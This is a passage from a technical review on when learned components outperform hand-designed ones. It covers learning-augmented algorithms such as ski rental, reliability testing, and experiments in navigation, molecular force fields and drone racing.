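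The simulations used signals with 30 entries and measurements with 28, and the results were averaged over 10,000 runs. With 100 examples, the generative estimator had the lower error as long as its built-in assumptions were correct. When it wrongly assumed that the entries of *y* were unrelated, the discriminative estimator had the lower error. As the number of examples grew, the discriminative estimator and the generative one with correct assumptions both approached the lowest achievable error, while the generative one with the wrong assumption stayed well above it.

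Shlezinger and Routtenberg call this mismatch small, but that seems to understate it, because neighbouring entries of the simulated signal have a correlation of about 0.82 and the wrong assumption sets it to zero. A milder mistake would presumably leave a smaller gap. The discriminative estimator's error also rises sharply when the number of examples is close to 28, the number of entries in the measurement. The setting is linear and Gaussian throughout, so it confirms the logic of the crossover, but finding where the crossover occurs in realistic tasks takes experiments.

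### No free lunch

The learned predictor in the crossover calculation had one assumption built in, that the answer is a weighted sum. David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem shows that learning always needs some assumption of this kind.

Wolpert's theorem shows that, averaged equally over every possible problem, all methods have the same error on cases outside the training data. A small example illustrates this. Suppose three inputs each have a label of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible labellings. The training data gives the labels of two inputs, leaving two possible labellings that differ only on the third. If all eight labellings were equally likely at the start, any method of guessing the third label would be right half the time, whether it was a neural network, an expert's rule or a coin flip.

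The no-free-lunch theorem does little to settle the choice between learned and hand-designed components, because it applies equally to both. Most of the problems it averages over look like random noise, and nobody needs to solve those. In real problems, by contrast, two nearly identical photographs usually show the same object. The theorem rules out a method that is best for every possible problem, but one method could still be best for almost every problem that people have. The theorem is therefore not an objection to Sutton's bitter lesson.

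### Using a prediction without trusting it

A predictor with a low average error can still be badly wrong now and then. Since 2018, computer scientists have designed algorithms that use learned predictions but have a proven limit on how badly they can perform, even when the predictions are terrible. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) introduces the idea with the ski-rental problem.

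A skier who does not know how many days the season will last can rent skis for one dollar a day or buy them for *B* dollars. Companies face the same choice between paying for cloud servers by the hour and reserving them for a year. A skier who knew the season's length would pay either *B* dollars or one dollar for each day, whichever is less. A skier with no prediction can rent at first and buy on day *B*, which never costs more than twice that amount.

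Suppose a learned component predicts the length of the season. A skier who always follows the prediction buys on day 1 if it is at least *B*, and otherwise rents all season. The cost is at most the best possible cost plus the prediction error. The skier therefore pays the least possible if the prediction is right, but there is no limit on the loss if it is wrong.

A compromise from 2018, by Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar, uses a number *λ* between 0 and 1. If the prediction is at least *B*, the skier buys on day *λB*. Otherwise the skier buys on day *B*/*λ*, if the season lasts that long. A small *λ* means a lot of trust in the prediction. Two numbers describe such a rule, and lower is better for both:

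- **Consistency** is the highest ratio of the rule's cost to the best possible cost when the prediction is exactly right.
- **Robustness** is the highest ratio over all predictions, however wrong.

Suppose the prediction is for a long season. A skier who buys on day *λB* pays a little under *λB* in rent and then *B* for the skis, so less than (1 + *λ*)*B* in total. If the prediction is right, the best possible cost is *B* and the ratio is below 1 + *λ*. If it is wrong, the worst case is a season that ends on the day of the purchase. The best possible cost is then only *λB*, and the ratio is close to (1 + *λ*)*B*/(*λB*) = 1 + 1/*λ*.

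If a prediction of a short season is right, the skier rents throughout, which is optimal. If it is wrong, the worst case is a season that reaches day *B*/*λ*. The skier has then paid almost *B*/*λ* in rent and pays *B* to buy, when buying at the start would have cost *B* in total. The ratio is again just under 1 + 1/*λ*. The rule therefore has a consistency of 1 + *λ* and a robustness of 1 + 1/*λ*.

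With *B* = 100 and *λ* = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200, and the guarantees are 1.5 and 3. The costs in dollars are as follows.

| Predicted days | Actual days | Best possible | Blind trust | Rule with *λ* = 0.5 | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 149 | 199 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 149 | 50 |
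| 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 299 | 199 |

Blind trust costs 100 times the best possible amount in one row and 10 times in another, while the compromise always costs less than three times that amount. However, the compromise costs more than blind trust in a 50-day season, and it costs 49 dollars more when a prediction of a long season is right.

### How much the protection has to cost

A cleverer rule cannot avoid this trade-off. Wei and Zhang (2020) give a short proof in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, and note that it also appears in two earlier papers. If a deterministic rule with a consistency of 1 + *λ* is given a prediction of a very long season, it has to buy on some day *t*. If the prediction is right, the rule costs *t* − 1 + *B* and the best possible cost is *B*, so consistency forces *t* to be at most *λB* + 1. If the season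 instead ends on day *t*, the rule costs the same but the best possible cost is *t*. The ratio is then 1 + (*B* − 1)/*t*, which is at least 1 + (*B* − 1)/(*λB* + 1). For large *B*, this bound approaches 1 + 1/*λ*.

Picking the purchase day at random helps on average. For *λ* = 0.5 and a high purchase price, the best randomised rule has a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54, compared with 1.5 and 3 without randomisation. Wei and Zhang proved that this trade-off is optimal too. These figures are based on expected costs, so a skier can still do worse in a single season.

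In other problems, bad predictions do less harm. For scheduling two jobs of unknown length on one processor, Wei and Zhang found a rule that comes arbitrarily close to the optimum when predictions are right and stays within twice the optimum when they are wrong. Bad predictions do even less harm in searches of a sorted list, because each comparison shows which way to go and the program can start correcting the error immediately. Ordinary binary search finds one entry among a million in about 20 comparisons. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii describe a search that starts at a predicted position and moves away from it in growing steps. It takes about 6 comparisons if the prediction is 8 places off, and about 40 if it is as wrong as possible.

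### Small errors and missing fallbacks

Consistency describes an algorithm's performance when its prediction is exactly right, which hardly ever happens in practice. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) study what happens when the prediction is slightly wrong. They call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error can worsen its performance to the robustness limit.

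In one of their examples, a searcher looks for a target on a long straight line without knowing the target's direction or distance. Without a prediction, the best fixed strategy is to walk out and back in alternate directions, doubling the distance each time. The searcher then walks at most 9 times the distance to the target. An established strategy with optimal consistency and robustness places one turning point at the predicted position. If each trip is twice as long as the one before, the searcher walks at most 3 times the distance to the target when the prediction is right and at most 9 times when it is wrong.

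Now suppose the prediction is 100 metres and the true distance is 101. The searcher turns round one metre too early, walks to a point 200 metres from the start in the other direction, and comes back before finding the target. The total walk is about 8.9 times the true distance, so an error of one metre removes almost all the benefit of the prediction.

Benomar and Perchet's remedy is to aim past the predicted position by a random margin. At one setting, the expected ratio for an exact prediction rises from 3 to at most 4, but the one-metre error now gives at most about 4.2, and the limit of 9 still holds. They also showed that the best-known algorithm for selling at the highest price in a sequence is brittle, and that a random adjustment helps there too. In ski rental, by contrast, the cost can rise gradually with the error while consistency and robustness stay optimal, although the rule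 that degrades most smoothly has a higher average cost.

A more basic limitation is the need for a safe alternative. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that combining a prediction with a cautious method works only if the cautious method has a proven limit of its own. Mixing the two at random is not enough. A skier who trusts the prediction blindly one time in ten still has no limit on the expected cost, because a tenth of an unlimited cost is unlimited.

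Switching to the safe method when something looks wrong is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues point out that a monitor can react only to signals that arrive in time, and only while the action is still reversible. For example, a safe steering controller can't help once the car has left the road. A hybrid used in practice may well have a fallback, but it has no guarantee of this kind without a proof that covers the switch.

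A guarantee for one component may not hold for the whole system. Suppose one component decides which servers to keep running, and a second schedules jobs at no more than 1.5 times the lowest cost possible on those servers. If a poor choice of servers makes even the best schedule four times as expensive as it would be with the best choice, the whole system can cost six times as much as necessary, even though the scheduler meets its guarantee.

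For many jobs people now give language models, such as summarising a patient's medical history, nobody has a method that works without predictions and has a proven limit on the harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that connecting a language model to one of these algorithms gives no guarantee without a new model of the problem and a new proof.

### How many clean tests are enough

If no proof limits the damage a component can do, evidence has to come from observing it. Suppose it fails independently with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So about 3/*p* trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below *p*, a result known as the rule of three.

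To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total. The 95% confidence level means that a component with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the component is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

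By this standard, a small test can rule out only high failure rates. AutoHarness's legality checkers had no failures in ten test runs per game, which rules out only a failure rate above about 26% per run.

The rule also assumes that test conditions match the conditions of use. A camera system might undergo all 30,000 trials in daylight but do 1% of its real work at night, where it fails half the time. Its failure rate in use would then be at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit that the test seemed to establish. More daylight trials would only make the testers more confident in the wrong number. This is the same problem as the *δ* term in the accuracy calculation, but here it makes the evidence unreliable as well as the component.

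### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

For some systems, even perfectly representative tests would take too long. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even a system that just meets this requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

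By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate below one per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar figure another way. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate *r*, and an observer initially treats every rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about *r* has density *t*₀e^(−*rt*₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−*rt*) over that belief gives a chance of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. This is one half when *t* = *t*₀, so an even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion hours without a failure first, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

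An observer with good reasons for confidence could start from a stronger belief, and Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons without finding enough of them:

- **Finding and fixing faults.** In one military-style command system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers find the frequent faults early and are left with the rare ones.
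- **A good track record.** If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12.
- **Several versions by separate teams.** These help less than expected, because an input that defeats one version is often difficult for the others.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may not match the real world.

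Combining such evidence justifies somewhat more confidence, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that it does not need such extreme reliability from software. They cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the plant needs. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, since that takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

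Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought it still held. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the results detects every failure. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on the dependability that anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

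### Do learned components face a higher barrier?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this tradition to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, so the rest must come from thoroughly understanding how each critical component works inside. They consider that infeasible for machine-learned components. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they conclude that engineers should aim to use AI safely rather than try to make the AI itself safe.

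This kind of proof is also hard to obtain for hand-designed software, which is what Littlewood and Strigini were writing about. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while accepting that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Holding learned components to a standard that ordinary flight software has never met would be inconsistent.

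In testing, the rule of three applies regardless of how a component was made, but learned and hand-written components can differ in the other evidence available. A programmer can read a short hand-written routine line by line and may be able to prove that it meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article distinguishes evidence that a program fails rarely from evidence that it contains no faults. The second kind is sometimes available for a simple routine, but nobody can get it by reading the millions of weights in a neural network.

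Ease of inspection depends more on a component's simplicity than on whether it was designed by hand. A trained formula with three weights is far easier to inspect than a hand-written program of a million lines. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, so readers and testers were unlikely to find them.

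Retraining also makes it harder to show that a component is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair, only a long run without failures can show that the repair did not introduce a new fault. Retraining may change every weight in a network, so a cautious engineer would restart the count each time. If a component handles 10,000 cases a month and gets new weights every month, the engineer can never use its record to show a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. Frequent retraining, the usual response to changing conditions, can therefore improve accuracy while weakening the evidence for trust. Retraining does not affect the ski-rental guarantee, which holds for every possible prediction and therefore for every version of the predictor.

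Putting an independent guard around a learned component reduces the testing needed. If the component fails once in 1,000 cases, the guard misses one in 1,000 of those failures, and their failures are independent, one case in a million goes wrong. Testers could check each part with about 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of three million for the whole system. But independence is a strong assumption, for the same reason that separately written programs fail together.

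The guard also needs accurate information about the world. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that a self-driving car perceives its surroundings through learned components whose accuracy engineers cannot assure. A hand-written rule for keeping a safe distance does not help if the perception system misses a pedestrian. The proof checker Lean does not have this problem, because everything it needs to check is in the proof.

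## Experiments that vary the amount of data and built-in knowledge

The crossover formula covers only simple weighted sums. To find where learning overtakes hand design in other tasks, researchers have trained networks on increasing amounts of data and compared them with hand-designed methods or with networks that have more built-in knowledge.

### Networks against exact knowledge

Before the disk task, Dagès and colleagues tried a simpler problem. Each signal *y* is a row of 32 numbers in which neighbouring numbers have a correlation of 0.95. A program again has to recover *y* from a measurement *x* = *Hy* + *w*, but this time the designer knows the blur *H* and the covariance matrices *R* of the signals and *N* of the noise *w*.

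With that knowledge, the designer can write down the Wiener filter, which estimates *y* as *Wx*, where *W* = *RH*ᵀ(*HRH*ᵀ + *N*)⁻¹. If the signal and the noise both follow normal distributions, as they do here, no method of any kind has a lower expected squared error. The error is the sum over all 32 numbers, so a program that always answered zero would score about 32. The Wiener filter scored 1.743 without any training data. The networks had these errors:

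| Training examples | Linear layer only | 1 convolution layer | 2 convolution layers | 3 convolution layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.204 | 12.386 | 15.614 | 20.395 |
| 100 | 2.295 | 3.662 | 3.789 | 4.911 |
| 1,000 | 1.811 | 1.924 | 2.051 | 2.167 |
| 10,000 | 1.751 | 1.799 | 1.842 | 1.869 |
| 100,000 | 1.748 | 1.762 | 1.767 | 1.771 |

The linear layer did best because the ideal answer, the Wiener filter, is also a matrix multiplication. The layer's excess error over the Wiener filter fell from 0.068 at 1,000 examples to 0.008 at 10,000, close to the tenfold drop that the crossover formula predicts. The deeper networks can represent many more functions, but none is better than the Wiener filter. With 100,000 examples, the deepest network still had a larger error than the linear layer had with 10,000.

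In the disk task, Pointflow's mean squared error, summed over the radius and the two coordinates of the centre, was 0.66. Always guessing the average radius and position would give an error of about 1,740. Dagès and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet both from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the pretrained networks, they retrained either all the weights or only the final layers.

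| Training images | Lowest error of any network | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 524 | AlexNet, retrained from ImageNet weights |
| 100 | 66 | AlexNet, retrained from ImageNet weights |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | VGG, retrained from ImageNet weights |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | VGG, from random weights |
| 100,000 | 0.42 | VGG, from random weights |

Only two of the nine combinations beat Pointflow overall, and both needed 100,000 images to do so. The frozen networks never came close. Even with 100,000 images, the best of them had an error of 40, so features that work for photographs of dogs and cars helped little in measuring a disk.

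The networks gained most where the hand-designed method was crudest. Pointflow estimates the radius from the length of its tracks, with an error of 0.26. The best network cut that error to 0.11 with 10,000 images and to 0.051 with 100,000. For the centre, where Dagès and colleagues had already improved Pointflow by fitting circles, the best network only reduced the error from 0.40 to 0.37.

Dagès and colleagues conclude that a hand-designed model is preferable when fewer than 10,000 training examples are available. This threshold is probably too low for these two tasks. In the full disk task, no network had matched the hand-designed model at 10,000 examples. The threshold also doesn't include the 100,000 labelled validation examples that the researchers used to choose the training step size, even for networks trained on ten images. However, the three image networks date from 2012 to 2015,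 and a newer pretrained model might need fewer examples.

The threshold is also specific to tasks where the designer's knowledge is exact, which is where hand-designed methods are hardest to outperform. Every image contains one circular edge, as Pointflow assumes, and the signals have the covariances that the Wiener filter uses. Dagès and colleagues expect networks to need even more data on real problems, because those are harder. But the hand-designed method would also do worse on real problems, since its equations would only approximate them, and this would make it easier to outperform. The experiments favored learning in other ways, with perfect labels and an unlimited supply of examples.

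### Equal weights and scarce data

Even very rough knowledge can beat training when data is scarce. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed this in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The task was to predict an outcome, such as how professors would later rate a graduate student, from a few measurements, such as test scores and earlier grades. The standard method, regression, uses past cases to fit a weight for each measurement. Dawes instead put all the measurements on the same scale and added them up with equal weights. The designer only had to choose the measurements and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

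Dawes measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the real outcomes. For the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois, equal weights reached a correlation of 0.60, and fitted weights reached 0.57 on cases outside the fitting data. For professors' ratings at the University of Oregon, equal weights reached 0.48 and fitted weights 0.38. Fitted weights did better at telling neurotic from psychotic patients, reaching 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights. That data set had 861 patients, while the two student data sets had about 100 people each.

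The crossover formula would predict this result with so few cases. The overlap between measurements also helps. Students with high grades tend to have high test scores too, so shifting weight from one to the other changes the prediction very little. The method does not protect against the designer adding a measurement with the wrong sign.

Regularised regression, now standard, lets statisticians compromise between preset weights and weights fitted only to the data. It pulls the fitted weights towards the preset values, and the pull has less effect as the amount of data grows.

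### Indoor navigation: the order reverses

The best-documented crossover comes from simulated robots. In PointGoal navigation, a program must steer a robot through an unfamiliar building to a goal, given the goal's position relative to the robot. The robot can move forward a short way or turn a few degrees. Researchers usually score the task by "success weighted by path length", or SPL. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores *l*/max(*l*, *p*), where *l* is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route taken.

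The hand-designed approach divides the job into four parts: locating the robot, mapping obstacles, planning a path across the map, and picking the next movement. Robot engineers call the first two together SLAM, for simultaneous localisation and mapping. The learned approach trains one network by trial and error to go from camera images to movements.

Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2019), in *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments*, gave a hand-designed pipeline and a learned network both colour images and exact depth measurements. In Matterport3D, a collection of scans of real buildings, the pipeline had an SPL of 0.70 and the network had 0.46 after 5 million training steps. A person steering by colour images alone reached 0.87. Mishkin and colleagues also tried training for 8 to 10 million steps, in case 5 million was too few, but found no significant improvement.

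In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Kojima and Deng (2019) found a larger gap in synthetic houses of three to five rooms. Their hand-designed agent reached the goal 78% of the time, while a network trained for up to 13 million steps reached it 20% of the time. More than 60% of the network's forward moves ended in a collision, compared with about 6% for the hand-designed agent.

*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator that ran at thousands of images per second instead of about a hundred, which made it possible to train for 75 million steps. A network with a depth camera matched the hand-designed pipeline after about 10 million steps in Gibson, a collection of smaller buildings, and after about 30 million in Matterport3D. By the end of training, the network scored 0.79 in Gibson and 0.54 in Matterport3D, compared with 0.51 and 0.39 for the pipeline. Savva and colleagues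 point out that if they had stopped at 5 million steps, they would have concluded that the hand-designed pipeline was better.

The size of that lead is less certain than its direction. Savva and colleagues reused Mishkin and colleagues' pipeline with its original settings, which suited another simulator. They also filtered out many of the easy routes in Gibson. If engineers had retuned the pipeline for the new simulator, the learned network might have needed more training to overtake it. The networks in the two experiments were also trained with different methods, so the extra training steps may not explain the whole reversal.

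Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) gave stronger evidence in *DD-PPO* by training for 2.5 billion steps, which would take a person about 80 years at one step per second. Training took less than three days on 64 graphics processors. Their best agent had an SPL of 0.948 on the Gibson test buildings, within about 5% of a program that knows the shortest route in advance. The agent had no map and no built-in procedure for making one. Performance reached 90% of its peak after 100 million steps and kept improving until about a billion.

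### What the navigation networks still depended on

These scores relied on sensors that do not exist, which gave Wijmans and colleagues' agents their exact position and heading at every step. An agent with only a colour camera had an SPL of 0 after 100 million training steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

The hand-designed pipelines performed much worse without accurate depth measurements. With colour images but no depth sensor, Mishkin and colleagues' pipeline kept losing track of its position, and its average SPL fell to 0.06, compared with 0.44 for the network. Kojima and Deng replaced exact depth measurements with estimates from a neural network. In the larger houses, their hand-designed agent's success rate dropped from 76% to 0.9%, while the trained agent's went from 18% to 14%. The hand-designed pipeline was designed for accurate depth, and each part passed its errors on to the next.

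Researchers later made the task more realistic by adding noise to the cameras and movements and removing the position sensor. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (2021), the best earlier system on this version used SLAM and reached the goal 64.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the best methods on the noise-free version.

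Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, traced the difficulty of realistic PointGoal navigation to the agent not knowing its exact position. When they gave a trained agent that information, it succeeded 99.8% of the time despite the other noise. So they trained a separate network to estimate how far the agent had moved between two consecutive images, and added up those estimates to track the goal. Success rose from 64% to 96% on validation buildings as they improved this network, and the complete system reached 94% on the public benchmark.

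Data and built-in knowledge both contributed to the gains. Increasing the training set from 500,000 image pairs to 5 million added 16 percentage points, and a larger network added 3. Giving the network the movement the robot had just attempted as an input added 8. The last 5 came from adding mirrored images and turns with the two images swapped. These are valid examples because a mirrored house is also a plausible house and a left turn in reverse is a right turn. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which Partsey and colleagues made the changes. The system no longer used an explicit map, but separating the navigator from the position tracker was still useful.

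A third option has appeared in the several years since these networks were built. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI agents with no training in navigation rival industrial-scale trained systems at following written directions through scanned buildings. In one version, the agents can also choose when to use six tools based on a SLAM system, the kind of hand-designed mapper that once controlled the robot.

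### Symmetry at larger scales

Richard Sutton's bitter lesson predicts a reversal like the one in navigation, and suggests that built-in knowledge in general should lose its value as data and computation grow. Networks for physics and chemistry are a good test of this because researchers know some properties of the correct answers exactly. When a molecule rotates, for example, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An *equivariant* network has this symmetry built in, so that *f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*) for every rotation *g* and input *x*. An ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from examples.

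Some successful systems learn about rotation from their training data instead of having that knowledge built into the network. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, uses an ordinary architecture and trains on rotated copies of its examples, a form of data augmentation.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with an equivariant network, which had a similar design but with the symmetry built in. Both had to predict the next positions of simulated solid objects that fall and collide. When data was scarce, the equivariant network was far better, but the standard network caught up if it trained for long enough on rotated copies of the data. With plenty of data, rotated copies made no difference, and the equivariant network's error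 was about half the standard network's across a thousandfold range of computing budgets.

The standard network's error falls as *C*^(−0.268) with computation *C*, according to its fitted curve, so halving the error takes about 13 times as much computation. This figure overstates the equivariant network's practical advantage, because Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, and networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. The equivariant network in particular used the hardware less efficiently. The ratio between the two fitted curves also shrinks slightly as computation grows, from about 2.3 to about 1.8, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true ratio may be constant.

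Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with computation. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Error again fell as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.142 for a network without the symmetry and 0.173, 0.255 and 0.403 for three networks with increasingly elaborate geometry built in. At those rates, halving the error takes about 130 times as much computation for the first network and less than 6 times as much for the last. The ordering was the same when they measured training time on identical hardware, which addresses the main objection to operation counts.

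Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the network to discover. But their four networks differ in more than symmetry. The best one improved further when they let it represent finer geometric detail, even though its symmetry stayed the same. Comparing the plain network with the simplest equivariant one probably isolates the effect of symmetry best, and their exponents were close, at 0.142 and 0.173. So the large gap is good evidence for well-designed geometric features, but weaker evidence for the symmetry constraint alone.

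Penalizing the plain network during training for breaking the symmetry left the exponent unchanged and made each training step take about six times as much computation. Training on rotated copies of the data prevented overfitting when the plain network reused a small data set 100 times, but it did not change the exponent either.

In both experiments, built-in symmetry still helped at the largest scales tested, but the results differ on whether the advantage grows with scale. Neither experiment reached the scale of the largest AI systems. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at 10¹⁹ operations per network, about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used.

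### True and false constraints

Building a constraint into a network limits the functions it can learn. If the constraint is true, the correct function is still among them, and training needs fewer examples and less computation because it doesn't have to rule out functions that violate the constraint. More data can shrink this benefit, but it cannot make a true constraint cause errors. Building in the constraint still takes engineering work and slows the network, so an ordinary network can be the better choice if it runs fast enough.

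A false constraint excludes the correct function from those a model can learn, so some error remains however much data is added, as with the wrong assumption in Shlezinger and Routtenberg's simulations. With little data, a false constraint may still help, as Dawes's equal weights did, because this minimum error can be smaller than the error from fitting a small sample without the constraint.

Whether a built-in assumption is true can depend on a small detail of the design. The falling objects in Brehmer and colleagues' experiments obey rotational symmetry only if the direction of gravity is one of the inputs and rotates with the scene. Without that input, a network with the symmetry built in could not predict which way a motionless ball would fall, because it would have to treat every direction alike. An ordinary network could still learn from the examples that things fall down.

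This helps to explain why built-in knowledge lost its value in navigation but kept it in chemistry. Any perfect predictor of forces has to obey rotational symmetry, because the correct forces rotate with the molecule. But a perfect navigator doesn't need a grid map with 10-centimetre cells like the one in Mishkin and colleagues' pipeline, and a network with enough training found another way to navigate. Before building in an assumption, a designer can ask whether a perfect component would have to satisfy it. If not, the assumption may still be the best choice for a small data set, but it is likely to limit performance as data grows.

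### Training and test conditions

In most of these experiments, the test cases came from the same source as the training cases. The same equation generated all of Dagès and colleagues' disks, and the same simulator produced all of Brehmer and colleagues' collisions. The navigation tests used new buildings, but usually from the same collection and always with the same kind of sensors. These conditions favour learned components, and the scores are not evidence of reliability under other conditions.

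Savva and colleagues tested one mild change by moving agents between the two collections of buildings, and learned agents still outperformed the hand-designed pipeline. A depth-camera agent trained in Gibson scored 0.68 in Matterport3D, compared with the pipeline's 0.39. That agent also beat the one trained in Matterport3D, probably because the smaller Gibson buildings are easier to learn in.

Methods that were nearly perfect on the noise-free task succeeded only about 5% of the time in early attempts to apply them directly to the noisy task, which used different sensors, according to Partsey and colleagues. Success later rose to 94% in a simulator whose movement noise imitates one particular robot, and Partsey and colleagues describe their first trials on that robot as promising. More generally, *NavRL++* (2026) still calls the transfer from simulation to reality "a fundamental and unresolved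 challenge" for components trained by trial and error, both in navigation and in grasping and handling objects.

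## Experiments that vary what the component is scored on

A component can train on the result people want or on a stand-in that is easier to calculate with. Drone racing is good for measuring the difference because the result people want is a single number, the lap time.

### Three controllers for one racetrack

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared two hand-designed controllers with a learned one. Each had to fly a four-rotor drone through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible.

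Finding the fastest flight from the drone's full equations of motion takes hours, so engineers who use optimal control have a planner work out a route before the flight and a controller keep the drone close to it. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC). Many times a second, it predicts the next short stretch of flight from the equations, finds the commands that score best over that stretch, and carries out only the first.

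The two hand-designed controllers use different cost functions. Trajectory tracking follows a plan that specifies the drone's state at each moment. Its cost is the squared difference between the actual and planned states, plus a similar term for the commands. Contouring control follows a path without a set schedule. Its cost falls as the drone advances along the path and rises as it strays.

The learned controller is a small neural network with no planned route, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its reward at time step *k* is

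*r*ₖ = ‖*g* − *p*ₖ₋₁‖ − ‖*g* − *p*ₖ‖ − 0.01‖*ω*ₖ‖

where *g* is the centre of the next gate, *p*ₖ is the drone's position and *ω*ₖ is its rate of rotation. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate. A collision costs 10 points, and finishing the race earns 10.

All three controllers used the same simplified model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in that model with random changes to thrust and drag, in a simulator with realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

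| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest when its model was roughly right and the drone stayed on course. But the fastest plan uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for correcting a deviation, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch.

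The learned controller still failed on 15% of its real flights. An earlier team had used trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit and succeeded on every flight, at 6.12 seconds a lap. That is about 0.8 seconds slower than the learned controller, which might be acceptable where a crash is not.

Song and colleagues later flew a learned controller on a more powerful drone. It completed all 15 test laps, which is only enough to rule out a failure rate above about 18% per lap. On another track it beat three champion human pilots, although it had near-perfect position data from motion-capture cameras and reacted with less delay than they did.

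### Separating the score from the method

The learned controller differed from the others in both what it was scored on and how it was optimised, so Song and colleagues changed one at a time. They first trained a network on exactly the cost that MPC uses for trajectory tracking, and it followed the plan less accurately than MPC did. Both controllers reached the optimal lap time of about 4.9 seconds in the simplified model, and both failed in the realistic simulator. These results suggest that reinforcement learning was no better than MPC at optimising the same cost.

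The researchers then kept reinforcement learning and changed the score. They trained one network to track the planned trajectory and another to make progress through the gates, without randomly varying the drone's physics for either. Both did well in the simplified model. In the realistic simulator, the tracking network failed and the gate-progress network passed every gate. The gate-progress network flew closer to the middle of each gate, which left more room for error. The tracking score discourages moving toward the middle because it penalises every departure from the plan, including safe ones.

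Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because "it optimizes a better objective". Their experiment supports this for the two networks, but the evidence about optimal control is incomplete. They could not test optimal control on gate progress because classic optimal-control methods cannot handle that score.

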